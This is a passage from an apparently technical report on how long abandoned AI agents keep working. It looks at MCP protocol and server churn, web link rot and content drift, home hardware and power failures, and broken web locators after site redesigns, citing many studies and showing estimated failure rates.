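The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools. An MCP client in the scaffold fetches the server's list of tools, shows the descriptions to the model and passes on the model's calls. If the developer renames a field, the model receives the new name the next time the client fetches the list. A server can run on the agent's own machine or on somebody else's.

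The protocol has had five dated versions from November 2024 to July 2026, about one every five months. The project that maintains it describes the latest as the largest revision so far (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In earlier versions, a client and server began with a handshake to agree on a version. A remote server could then issue a session number, which the client had to repeat in every later request. The July 2026 version removes the handshake and the session, and each request includes its own protocol version.

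*MCP is going stateless, and the upgrade breaks in both directions*, a developer's blog post, calls MCP's move to a stateless design a "hard fork". A client and a server can't work together if one supports only the old handshake and the other supports only the new method. An abandoned agent with an old client therefore depends on server owners continuing to support the handshake. The error code for a missing resource also changed from -32002 to -32602, so a scaffold that checks for the old number will no longer recognise the error.

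Earlier versions had no formal policy on removing features, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A feature must now be deprecated for at least 12 months before it is removed, and the project expects later revisions to be much less disruptive. This policy covers only the standard, so the owner of a server can still drop an old version, or close the server, at any time.

In practice, old versions have stayed in use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that many clients still used an older connection method, SSE, after it was deprecated. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) tested 195 working servers in August 2026 with a client built for the June 2025 version, and 192 of them accepted that version. The test left out any server that no longer supported the old handshake, but few can have dropped it in the weeks since the new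 version came out.

### MCP servers that disappear or change

Individual servers seem much less durable than the protocol. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) tested 1,869 remote servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. At that pace, half of the working servers would fail within about five months, and only one in five would last a year. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to software conflicts after updates. The most common error was "bad request", which may also mean that a server had changed and the test's requests were out of date, as an abandoned agent's would be.

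*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports even faster losses. Of 464 servers found on the open internet, 193 were unreachable about three days later. Many were probably short-lived experiments on shared hosting, which developers would be unlikely to choose for an agent meant to last.

A copy of the server on the agent's own machine can't vanish like this, but it may not start. Afsar drew 400 installable servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without supplying credentials or making repairs. Only 48.8% completed the handshake. Another 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed for other reasons, though some of these might have started on a second attempt. In a hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers, 67% started, so an operator who chooses carefully can expect better results. The registry is also very young. It grew from 16,548 to 24,135 servers in 39 days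 that summer, so nobody yet knows how long an established server lasts.

Servers that survive often change their tools. Liu and colleagues traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest version and 22.1% had been removed. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a separate census of the registry, in which 51.1% of servers with several versions had changed what they advertised, usually silently. Another 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host, and the protocol doesn't notify installed clients of such a move. An agent with the old address will keep calling it until that host stops answering. An operator can stop a local server's tools from changing by pinning its version.

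### Whether a model copes better than fixed code

After the agency renames `station` to `station_id`, a model can read the error, check the tool's current description and try again, which fixed code can't do. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy tested this in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a home computer. They renamed fields, left outdated examples in the descriptions and added similar tools as distractions. If the model wrote an invalid call, the scaffold returned a description of the exact error and let it try again.

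These changes made the model fail 22 tasks in one test and 45 in another that it had previously done correctly. With the error details, it recovered 19 and 33 of them. A plain retry raised accuracy on the second test only from 59% to 61%, compared with 80% when the model had the details. An agent therefore benefits most when the service returns detailed errors or the scaffold checks each call against the current description. The changes were artificial, but they resembled nine of the 11 real changes that the researchers looked up at Stripe, a payment company, and Notion, a note-taking service. The other two were larger restructurings, which the experiment didn't cover.

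A model can also fail where a program with hard-coded calls would have kept working. Liu and colleagues had a model make realistic changes to 123 MCP servers over several rounds and told it to preserve their original functions. After five rounds, task completion scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4, 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, an agent looking for morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai originally searched by city name and found them all. After a new description included the option to look up station codes, the agent searched by code and found only the trains between two particular stations. A hard-coded program would have kept sending the city names.

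In both experiments, adding new tools did more damage than most other changes. A model may choose a new tool that fixed code would not call. Newer models may be less affected.

Adding a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score on the changed servers from 6.2 to 6.7 out of 10. But *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that saved records of successful calls become invalid when an interface changes, and that few systems check for this. An agent that relies on old records instead of the current description may repeat a call that no longer works.

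Some changes can't be fixed by rewording the request. If a service has closed, the agent would need to find another with the same data, open an account there and connect it to the scaffold. If a service starts charging, an agent without money and a way to pay can't keep using it, even if the error message is clear. A new identity check may require the operator in person. A second search tool would have worked as a fallback for Bing's only if it didn't also use Bing's API.

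Changes that produce no error are harder to notice. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged plausible wrong values from their tools far less often than explicit errors. A model might question a river level of 240 metres, but if the agency switched the API to a different measuring station and the figure became 2.9 instead of 2.4, the model would have no reason to doubt it.

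## How fast web pages disappear or change

Both example agents depend on three web pages. A page can disappear from its address (link rot), or its contents can change while the address keeps working (content drift). Researchers have measured link rot many times, but their estimates of how long half of a set of pages takes to disappear range from one year to more than 14.

### Ten years of missing pages

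The best-known recent measurement is *When Online Content Disappears*, by Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) at the Pew Research Center in the United States. They randomly sampled about 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023 from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly collects copies of web pages. They used the March and April collection where there was one. In October and November 2023 they tried to open all of the nearly one million addresses.

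A page counted as inaccessible if its domain no longer existed or the server returned one of nine error codes, such as 404 ("not found"). Any other result counted as accessible, even if the server refused automated visitors or sent an error page with a success code. The figures therefore probably understate how many pages were inaccessible.

By this test, 38% of the pages from 2013 and 8% of the pages from 2023 were gone. Common Crawl had collected the 2023 pages about half a year earlier. Across all the years, 16% of pages were missing from sites that still worked, and another 9% had disappeared along with their whole site.

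If 62% of pages survive ten years at a constant failure rate λ, the survival formula gives exp(−10λ) = 0.62, so λ = −ln(0.62) / 10, or about 4.8% a year. At that rate, the half-life, the time in which half the pages disappear, is ln(2) / λ, or about 14.5 years.

Newer pages disappeared faster than a constant rate of 4.8% a year predicts. At that rate, only 2% to 3% of the 2023 pages would have been gone by the time of the check, but 8% were, which corresponds to about 15% a year. Of the 2021 pages, 22% were gone after two and a half years, twice the 11% predicted. Losses then seem to slow, since 32% of the 2019 pages were gone, only six percentage points less than for the 2013 pages. This comparison is rough, because each year has its own sample, and only 26% of the older 2017 pages were gone.

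The most likely explanation is that the web contains both short-lived and durable pages, and the short-lived ones go first, as in a mixed group of agents. Two older studies found a similar pattern in the web addresses cited in scientific papers, according to *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine*. One found an initial loss of 20% and then 10% a year, the other 23% and then 5% a year. But some of the second study's addresses had never worked. In a sample of 300 invalid ones, 32% contained syntax errors or were made-up examples.

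Pinboard (2011), a bookmarking service, found no such slowdown. It checked 300 of its users' public bookmarks for each year from 1997 to 2011 and concluded that about a quarter disappear every seven years, at a steady pace. Losing a quarter of the original pages every seven years leaves 50% after 14 years, while losing a quarter of the remaining pages each time leaves 56%. That difference is hard to detect with 300 addresses a year. The overall rate of loss is close to Pew's ten-year average. Bookmarked pages are more like an agent's pages than randomly sampled pages are, because somebody chose them as worth returning to.

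### Turnover on German university websites

In *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) found much faster losses. They used 15 crawls of German university websites from December 2013 to December 2021. In a crawl, a program collects pages by following links from one to the next. Each crawl started from about 150 university sites and stopped after about 100 million records.

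They did not check whether old addresses still opened. Instead, they measured what share of the addresses in one crawl appeared again in another crawl t years later, and fitted a formula:

share found again = c × αᵗ

In the best fit, a single crawl reaches 46% of the available addresses (c = 0.46), and 73% of addresses survive a year (α = 0.73). Only about 34% of the addresses in one crawl appear in another a year later, because the second crawl misses more than half of those that still exist. About 27% of addresses disappear each year, which gives a half-life of 2.2 years. At that rate, only 4% would remain after ten years, compared with 62% in Pew's sample.

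A constant rate fitted these overlaps well, but *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) also counted the new addresses that each further crawl added, and no single rate explained both. A better model has a core of about 6% of addresses that never disappear, while the rest turn over faster than 27% a year. For whole domains in Common Crawl, the core is about 40%. The 6% and 40% figures come from different crawlers, and the size of the core depends partly on which addresses a crawler keeps visiting.

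### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap between 4.8% and 27% a year comes from different definitions of loss. A page that still opens can drop out of the German crawls because other pages no longer link to it or because the crawler reaches its limit before getting to it. When a university moves its site from http to https, the old addresses usually redirect to the new ones. Pew's check followed redirects and would count such a page as accessible, but a comparison of exact addresses would count it as lost.

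The samples also differ. Common Crawl favours sites that are easy to reach through links from other sites, which probably last longer than average. The German crawls go deep into a small number of sites and include many minor pages.

A third large sample shows higher losses than Pew's. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) checked 27.3 million pages first saved between 1996 and 2021 by the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages. In 2023, 35% still worked. Among those that had stopped working, home pages had lasted a median of 8.8 years and deeper pages 1.3 years.

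These medians exclude pages that were still alive, so they understate how long pages last. They also make newer pages seem shorter-lived than older ones, because a page first saved in 2015 and dead by 2023 can't have lived for more than eight years. Among pages first saved from 2012 to 2021, about 40% of both kinds still worked, so front pages had lost most of their advantage. The sample also isn't meant to represent the web as a whole. *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (2025), by the same team, explains that they thinned out popular domains and removed 90% of the domains with a single address.

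Studies also disagree about how to count pages that refuse automated visitors. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) found that 9% of 6,661 addresses returned "not found" and another 4% refused its automated visitor. Pew would count the refusals as accessible, whereas Garg and colleagues would count them as dead. For an agent, a page that refuses it is as bad as a missing one unless the agent can get past the block.

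In the newest measurement, from September 2026, Huang, Li and Liu (*Beyond "[at]"*) tried to open the homepages of 28,947 computer scientists from a public directory, and 29% were inaccessible. About a fifth of the failures were sites that blocked the crawler. The directory doesn't give the age of each address, so the result can't be converted to a yearly rate, but it does show that a list in current use can contain many dead addresses.

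### Working addresses with the wrong contents

Of the scholars' homepages that Huang and colleagues could open, 26% redirected to another address. In 36% of these redirects, or 9% of all the homepages that opened, the final page wasn't the scholar's but one such as the university's front page or a staff directory. A check for a success code alone would miss most of these cases. Some domains had passed to new owners who used them for gambling.

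A soft 404 is an error page sent with a success code. Some servers show a friendly message, or the site's front page, for any address that doesn't match a page. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the address of an old job advertisement on an alumni site now leads to the university's front page. The address of a 2006 conference later showed unrelated material, according to *Is This a Good Title?* (2010).

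Nobody knows how much such pages distort the surveys. The poster version of *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* mentions a preliminary analysis in which soft 404s did not inflate the share of working pages. However, wrong destinations were common in the homepage study.

A minimum text length can filter out some error pages and paywalls. For *MegaWika 2*, Barham, May and Van Durme (2025) collected the web pages that Wikipedia cites and discarded any text of fewer than 100 words, because text that short often comes from an error page or a paywall. They kept text for 63 million of 172 million citations, although their program also skipped slow and very long pages. This filter would reject a river page that contained only one figure and a date. Agent A's scaffold could instead check that the page contains the measuring station's name and today's date.

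Content drift is harder to measure, because researchers have to decide how much a page may change and still count as the same. Macgregor and Davidson (2025), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, cite two studies of scholarly references. A 2016 study found that more than 75% of references led to content that had changed since being cited. A 2017 study of doctoral theses found drift in about 50% of references and link rot in 23%. A change may be anything from a corrected date to a new subject, so the share of pages that would mislead a reader is much lower.

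These percentages have little bearing on the river page, which has to change every day to be useful. A program that compared the page's text with the previous day's would report drift every day. A dangerous change, such as a switch from metres to centimetres or to another station, might alter only one word. A new layout can also make an agent fail even when the information stays the same.

### From random pages to an agent's pages

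The table applies both constant rates to the example agents' three pages and assumes that the pages fail independently.

| Time since the operator left | All three pages remain, at 4.8% a year | All three remain, at 27% turnover a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 87% | 39% |
| 2 years | 75% | 15% |
| 5 years | 49% | 1% |
| 10 years | 24% | Almost none |

The slower rate is probably more accurate for these pages, because an operator picks pages in regular use and the faster rate counts addresses that still open as losses. If losses are fastest early, an address that has worked for years is also safer than a new one. Choosing an official site does not guarantee that an address will last. Chapekis and colleagues found that 6% of the links on American government pages led to missing pages, and that city governments' pages were the most likely to contain broken links.

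The front page of a large service, such as a webmail site, can keep the same address for decades, so the rate at which random pages disappear is a poor guide for an agent that uses only that page. Interfaces for programs may not last as long as the sites they belong to. Macgregor and Davidson found that more than 20% of Europe's research repositories were dead, as were more than 40% of the interfaces through which programs collect their records. Some repositories had reopened at a new domain without redirecting visitors from the old one.

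An agent with a fixed list of addresses can't follow a page that moves. One that can browse and search has a better chance of finding it, since nearly two-thirds of the missing pages in Pew's sample belonged to sites that still worked. If the river agency has moved its page, the agent may find it from the agency's front page.

There is some evidence that searching can recover missing pages and contact details. *Evaluating Methods to Rediscover Missing Web Pages from the Web Infrastructure* (2009) cites a study from 2000 which found that between 23% and 53% of the web addresses in computer science papers were invalid, but that a partly manual search cut the share still inaccessible to 3%. Huang and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 look for scholars' email addresses where simpler methods had found none. By following links and searching within sites, it found an address for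 half of 3,573 scholars. Both searches were for something with a known name, and neither required finding a page that somebody updates daily.

A search can also return a saved copy of a dead page, which is a bad substitute for some tasks. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that 26% of the addresses in Pew's full data were dead, and that the Wayback Machine had copies of more than half of them. A saved copy is as good as the original for an agent that needs an old document, but for the river task it is worse than an error, because the agent would enter an old river level in both forms as today's.

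## Hardware failure and power loss on self-hosted machines

Agent B runs on a desktop computer in its operator's home, and nobody will replace a part that breaks. Most evidence on how often computer parts fail comes from data centres, where the air is cleaner and the power steadier than in a home, but the machines usually work much harder. The computer may also stay off after a power cut, even if every part still works.

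### Disks and solid-state drives

The cloud storage company Backblaze publishes daily records of its disks. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reports that 1,498 of the company's 354,415 hard disks failed from April to June 2026, an annualized rate of 1.73%. The rate for all of 2025 was 1.36% (Backblaze, 2026). Failure rates vary far more between disk models than from year to year. One 22-terabyte model failed at 0.55% a year, while a 10-terabyte model with an average age of more than eight years failed at 9.33%.

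In *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, Amer and Long (2026) found a failure rate of 1.58% a year across the full record of two million years of disk operation. The rate rose from 1.09% in a disk's first year to 2.70% in its seventh. These figures include disks that technicians removed because they seemed likely to fail, some of which would have lasted longer in an unattended machine. For eight recent models, Amer and Long estimate that 90% to 98% of disks survive five years and 73% to 94% survive ten. The ten-year figures depend heavily on assumptions, because only 2% of the record comes from disks more than eight years old.

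An operator with one disk may face a much higher risk of failure than these averages suggest, depending on the disk's model and manufacturer. Of Backblaze's disks of one 3-terabyte Seagate model, 2.7% failed in 2012 and 47.2% in 2014. HGST disks failed at 41% of the rate of Seagate disks of similar age, size and temperature, according to *Are There Manufacturer Differences in Hard-Drive Reliability?* (Siemroth and Park, 2026), which used data on 443,156 Backblaze disks observed between 2013 and mid-2025.

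A recent desktop computer probably has a solid-state drive, which has no moving parts. Backblaze uses a few thousand of these, mainly to start its servers. Amer and Long counted 124 failures in 14,800 drive-years, or 0.84% a year. The rate was 2.0% in the first year and no more than 0.8% in any of the next six. They left out one model in which 108 of 110 drives were marked as failed almost at once, which could be a bad batch or a recording error. The overall rate was 1.40% with that model and some drives of unknown age included. The oldest drives were eight years old, so the data can't show when solid-state drives wear out.

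Disks also monitor themselves and record signs of damage. Backblaze's hard disks failed at a rate of 0.40% a year if they had no warning and 16.3% if they had one, partly because its technicians act on the same warnings. Agent B's scaffold could read these records each morning and copy the agent to a second disk, but only if its operator had installed that disk and written the code.

### Graphics processors

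The best-known figures on graphics processors (GPUs) come from Meta's training of the language model Llama 3, which used 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors for 54 days. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty processors caused 30.1% of them and faults in the processors' memory 17.2%, according to the summary in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). This gives a yearly rate:

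16,384 processors × 54 days ÷ 365 = 2,424 processor-years

419 interruptions × (30.1% + 17.2%) = 198 interruptions

198 ÷ 2,424 = 8.2% per processor-year

(Meta's table counts 148 faulty processors, which is 35% of 419 and not 30.1%. With that count, the rate is 9.1%.)

A newer Meta training job was more reliable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 processors with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, or 0.84 per server a year. Faults in the processors or their memory caused 30% of these. If each server held eight processors, as is usual, the rate of such faults was 0.84 × 0.30 ÷ 8, or 3.2% per processor-year. Salpekar and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to earlier repairs and the quick removal of malfunctioning processors, neither of which Agent B would get.

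Many interruptions leave the processor usable. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 processors in which restarting the program resolved 73%. Both figures include failures with other causes, so they are only a rough guide to processor faults. Applying them to the two Meta rates suggests that between 0.9% and 6.3% of processors a year needed a reset, repair or replacement. That range still overstates permanent failures, because it includes processors that only needed a reset. Counting the machines that operators take out of service wouldn't give the permanent failure rate either, because *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) points out that operators also exclude slow machines and ones they only suspect are faulty.

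A home graphics card is under less strain in most respects. A training job keeps thousands of processors busy day and night, and an error in one can stop them all. Agent B's card may work for ten minutes a day, or 0.7% of the time, so a brief memory error will rarely coincide with the agent's work. The card also lacks the fast links to other processors that are included in Meta's figure, and it usually has a simpler kind of memory. But dust collects in a home computer, summers are hot, and a card that heats up and cools down every day can develop cracked solder joints. Data-centre results disagree on which part is weakest. Memory was the largest cause of interruptions in Meta's newer job, but *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which covers two and a half years of errors on an American research system, found memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest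 of the processor.

A damaged processor can also keep running but produce wrong numbers. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. A fault like this on Agent B's card could make the model write nonsense, which the scaffold would probably reject. It could also occasionally make the model misread a river level, and the scaffold wouldn't reject that error.

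If the card fails completely, the agent can keep running, because many programs that run open-weight models can use the computer's main processor instead. The model then answers much more slowly, but the river task has no tight deadline. The operator has to set up this fallback in advance and install enough ordinary memory to hold the model.

### Memory, power supplies and fans

*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009), still the standard field study of ordinary memory, followed most of Google's servers for two and a half years. Each year, about a third of the machines had at least one correctable error, and 1.3% had an error that the hardware could detect but not correct. Most home computers can't correct memory errors, so the more common kind would pass unnoticed, crash a program or change a stored number. Few of these errors mean the memory is permanently broken.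 In the newer Meta job, faults in the servers' main memory caused only two of the 678 interruptions, or about 0.25% per server-year.

Cooling faults caused another two. That is weak evidence about Agent B, because servers have several fans and can often survive the loss of one. If a desktop's processor fan stops, the processor slows itself down and may switch off under load. A graphics card does much the same, so the agent might still finish a short job.

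Field data on power supplies are scarce and mostly old. In a 2007 study of replacement records, Schroeder and Gibson found that power supplies made up 35% of replaced parts at one internet company, 10% at another and 2% in a research cluster, compared with 18%, 49% and 31% for disks. A power supply could therefore be a much greater or a much smaller risk than a disk. Fans made up 8% and 2% of replaced parts at the two companies. Data-centre servers tend to have two power supplies, while a desktop has one.

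### How often the power fails

The average American electricity customer was without power for about 11 hours in 2024, mostly because of hurricanes, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Excluding major events, the average is about two hours in a typical year. American customers lose power 1 to 1.5 times a year on average, not counting cuts of a few minutes or less. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency put the 2024 average at about 12 minutes for unplanned cuts longer than three minutes, excluding disasters. If a typical cut lasted an hour, a German household would have one about every five years.

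For an abandoned computer, the number of power cuts matters more than their length, because even a two-second cut can switch off a desktop. Official statistics leave out cuts this short. Averages also hide large local differences, since a house at the end of a rural line may lose power many times a year.

Losing power may also wear out the hardware. Amer and Long found that disks switched off and on one to three times a year failed 30% more often than disks switched off less than once a year, and those switched 10 to 30 times a year failed 80% more often. Some of the difference could be because technicians restart machines that already have problems.

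### What happens when the power returns

A setting in the computer's firmware, the built-in program that starts the machine, controls whether it turns back on after a power cut. The usual options are to stay off, turn on, or return to the previous state. Many desktops are sold set to stay off. At one to one and a half power cuts a year, half of American machines with that setting would be off within about six to eight months, even if nothing broke.

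A coin-sized battery on the main board, which usually lasts several years, keeps the clock running while the power is off. Once the battery is flat, each power cut resets the clock, and certificate checks fail until the machine gets the correct time over the internet. Some boards also return to their default firmware settings, which may include staying off when power returns. Others stop at a message until someone presses a key.

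If the disk is encrypted, the computer may then wait for a password. The operator can avoid this by storing the key in a security chip on the main board, which releases it if the startup software is unchanged. A firmware update or an altered setting can stop the chip from releasing the key, and Windows then requires a 48-digit recovery key that only the operator has.

Modern file systems keep a journal of unfinished changes and use it to repair themselves after a sudden stop. Sometimes the damage is too great to repair this way, and a Linux machine starts in an emergency mode that waits for an administrator. If the power fails while the scaffold is overwriting the agent's settings, that file may also end up half old and half new. A scaffold can avoid this by writing the settings to a new file and replacing the old one only when the new one is complete.

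The agent's programs must also start by themselves. A program that the operator launched by hand in a terminal window won't restart after a reboot. A visible Chrome window needs someone to log in, unless the operator turned on automatic login. Linux can register a program as a service, start it with the machine and restart it after a crash. But by default it waits only a tenth of a second between attempts and stops trying after five starts within ten seconds. A service that exits when it has no internet connection can use up its five attempts before the home router finishes starting, and then stay off until the next reboot. A longer wait between attempts prevents this.

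The router normally recovers without help after a power cut. It can also freeze while the power is on, and the household usually fixes this by unplugging it for a few seconds. A cheap timer plug can do this automatically by cutting the router's power for a minute every night, as long as the plug keeps working.

### Backup batteries

An uninterruptible power supply is a battery unit that powers a machine when mains power fails. A small one can run an idle desktop for perhaps ten to thirty minutes, which is long enough for the brief interruptions that official statistics leave out but not for a two-hour outage.

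During a long power cut, software can protect the file system by shutting the computer down cleanly before the battery runs out. But if mains power returns after the shutdown and before the battery is empty, the computer never loses power, so the firmware setting that would switch it back on has no effect. Good software avoids this by having the battery unit cut its output after the shutdown and restore it later.

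Lead-acid batteries, the common type, last about three to five years, and lithium ones can last around ten. A worn-out battery may be worse than none, because some units switch off the connected computer when they test a weak battery, or fail to turn back on after a power cut. An operator who expects an agent to outlast the battery might do better to rely on the firmware setting alone.

### The yearly chance of permanent failure

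The table combines these risks for a machine that its operator has set to restart automatically. The figures for the solid-state drive, graphics card and memory draw on the field data above, with the lower values allowing for a home machine's lighter load. The rest are rough judgements, since no large study covers home routers or desktop power supplies. The last row is based on two power losses a year, each with a 2% chance that the machine doesn't restart. Its low value uses one loss every two years and a 1% chance, and its high value uses three losses a year and a 5% chance.

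| Cause | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2% |
| Graphics card | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |
| Memory | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Power supply | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
| Fans | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Main board and processor | 0.3% | 1% | 2% |
| Router | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Failed restart after a power loss | 0.5% | 4% | 15% |
| Combined rate per year | 3.7% | 11.8% | 36.3% |

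With the survival formula, the combined rates give a chance of permanent failure in the first year of about 11%, with a range from 4% to 30%. At the central rate, half of such machines would still be running after nearly six years. The low rate would give a half-life of almost 19 years, which is hard to believe, because parts wear out and the rates would rise well before then. (Some computers have run for decades, but they are survivors from a much larger number.)

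The largest item in the central column, failure to restart after a power loss, is also the easiest to change. A machine set to stay off after a power loss would stop at the first one. With an average of two losses a year, it would have an 86% chance of stopping within the first year from that cause alone. A better disk would barely change that risk.

### Why Agent A rarely notices hardware faults

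Agent A's server suffers the same kinds of fault, but other people deal with them. Backblaze lost about 16 disks a day in the spring of 2026 but kept storing its customers' files, because it keeps enough spare data on other disks to rebuild what was lost. Most rented cloud servers are virtual machines, which are programs that imitate a whole computer, so the cloud company can start one on different hardware if the original breaks. Batteries and diesel generators supply electricity during power cuts.

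At most, the agent goes through an unexpected restart. Its programs still have to start automatically, but nobody has to press a button or type a disk password, unless the operator added encryption that requires one.

Rented machines can still need someone to act when hardware fails. If the operator rented a whole physical machine, the hosting company will replace a dead disk but usually leaves the customer to reinstall the software. When Amazon's cloud finds that the hardware under a virtual machine is failing beyond repair, it may email the customer a date on which it will stop the machine. The customer can then restart it on new hardware in a minute, but an abandoned agent has nobody to do this.

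## Website redesigns and bot defences as causes of failure

An agent can fail on a website that is still online at its old address. A redesign may move or rename a form field the agent has to fill in, or the owner may start blocking automated visitors. An agent with a capable model can adapt to many redesigns, but only the owner can give it permission to use the site.

### How a program finds a button

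A browser turns each web page into a tree of elements, such as forms, boxes and buttons. Each element has a type and a position in the tree, and most have visible text or attributes, such as an identifier. A locator is a stored description that lets a program find an element again.

*Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test script for a classified ads website. The script finds the search bar with the locator `input[name="sPattern"]`, which matches an input box named "sPattern" in the page's code. If the site's developers change that name, the script stops when it can't find the search bar. Such a script fits only one version of the site, even if a language model wrote it.

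Suppose one of the angling clubs redesigns its form. The new form starts with a box for water temperature, all the identifiers are new, and the button is labelled "Submit" instead of "Send".

| What the program stored | Example | Result after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the page structure | The first box in the form | Enters the river level as the temperature |
| Identifier | `#lvl` | Finds nothing and stops |
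| Another attribute | `input[name="level"]` | Works if the club kept the internal name |
| Visible text | A button that reads "Send" | Finds nothing and stops |
| Image | A picture of the old button | Finds nothing, or a button that looks similar |

The worst result is a locator that matches the wrong element, because the program carries on. Kluge and Stocco (2025), in *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications*, found a case on the home page of Zoom, the video-call company. In September 2022, the second item in a list in the top bar was a link for phoning the company. By January 2023, the second item was a "Support" button, so the old locator found that button instead.

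An agent that uses a language model to choose each click doesn't need stored locators, because the model picks from a current list of the page's elements or a screenshot. Each choice only has to stay valid until the next click. The agent does rely on stored locators if its operator writes fixed code for routine steps to save money, or if it saves and reuses a procedure that worked.

### How often stored locators break

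Software testers have studied broken locators for years because they use scripts to click through their own websites after each change. In *Why do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella (2016) classified the failures of tests that replay a person's recorded clicks. They found 1,065 breakages across 453 versions of eight web applications, and about 74% of the breakages involved locators that no longer matched.

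Newer testing tools still have this problem. For *ReproBreak* (2026), de Moura and Mehboob looked for locator changes in 359 open-source projects that use such tools. They reproduced the changes in the four projects that had the most, and confirmed 449 breaks.

Neither study shows how long a script lasts. *Who's to Blame?* (2025) tracked repaired scripts for tasks on real websites, and 81.7% broke again within six months. If they broke at a constant rate, half would break within about two and a half months, and only 3% would last a year.

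Kluge and Stocco's data suggest a similar failure rate. They followed 933 elements on the home pages of 30 popular web applications from 2018 to 2023, with a snapshot every four months. From one snapshot to the next, 19% of elements could no longer be found by either their identifier or their position in the page. A script for one club's website needs about six locators, three to log in and three to enter and submit the level and date. If each had a 19% chance of breaking every four months, independently of the others, 86% of such scripts would break within six months. This is close to 81.7% partly by luck, since the studies covered different sites and one redesign usually breaks several locators at once. A small club also probably redesigns its website less often than a large company.

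A program can sometimes find an element again after its locator breaks. Kluge and Stocco tested a method called Similo, which compares the old element with every element on the new page:

score = sum over all properties of (weight × similarity)

The properties include the element's type, identifier, position, visible text and neighbouring text. Each similarity lies between 0 and 1, and properties that tend to stay the same count three times as much as the others. Similo picks the element with the highest score. Without using a language model, it found 95.8% of the elements whose locators had broken. A version that the researchers tuned on the same data found 98.8%.

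These rates apply to changes over four months. On older test data, where versions were one to five years apart, Similo found only 79.6% of the elements whose locators had broken, and the best variant found 86.8%. An agent that saves a new description of an element after each successful run should therefore do better than one that still uses the description its operator saved before leaving.

Similo also always picks an element, even if none fits. On Zoom's new page, it wrongly matched the old "Join" button to the "Sign Up Free" button. The tests included only elements that still existed in the new version, so they don't show how often Similo would pick a wrong element because a club had removed the right one.

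### Models on redesigned websites

A model that reads the page each time can manage without locators, but it may fail even when nothing has changed. Chevrot and colleagues had agents carry out 113 written test cases on three web applications and judge whether each test passed. Their best agent gave the correct verdict only about 60% of the time. Newer models should do better, but an ordinary script gives the same result until the site changes.

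To isolate the effect of design, *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six designs from the early web to the present. The contents and the 231 tasks are the same in every design. The study tests small open-weight models that Agent B could run.

One of these models, Qwen-3 VL 8B, completed 20% to 28% of the tasks, depending on the design, when it read the page's code. When it used screenshots with numbered labels on the elements, it completed 3% to 21%. People completed about 97%. Ishmam and Marino suggest that the code is more reliable across designs because the look of websites has changed more than their underlying structure.

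Extra training on a single website design made a model less adaptable. After training on the oldest design, Qwen-3 4B completed 23% of tasks on that design, but its score on the fifth, which imitates current websites, fell from 19% to 10%. Training on five designs instead raised its score on the sixth, which was not used in training, from 23% to 30%.

These models are weak by late-2026 standards, and the designs span far more change than an agent would usually meet in a few years. But the direction of the result still matters for Agent B, whose model will stay the same while the websites get newer. An operator could reduce the risk by using a general model instead of one trained specifically on the clubs' current forms, and by giving it the page's code as well as screenshots.

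### When an agent's notes become out of date

Many agents save procedures that worked and consult them later. After a redesign, these notes can do more harm than good. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) tested this on GitLab, a web application for managing software projects. Three systems built their memories on version 15.7, then attempted 180 tasks on versions 16.11 and 18.9. They did each task once with the old memory and once from a fresh start. The table shows the results on version 18.9, which came out about three years after 15.7.

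| System | Fresh start | With memory from version 15.7 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% | +0.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% | −11.1 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.9% | 34.4% | −14.4 |

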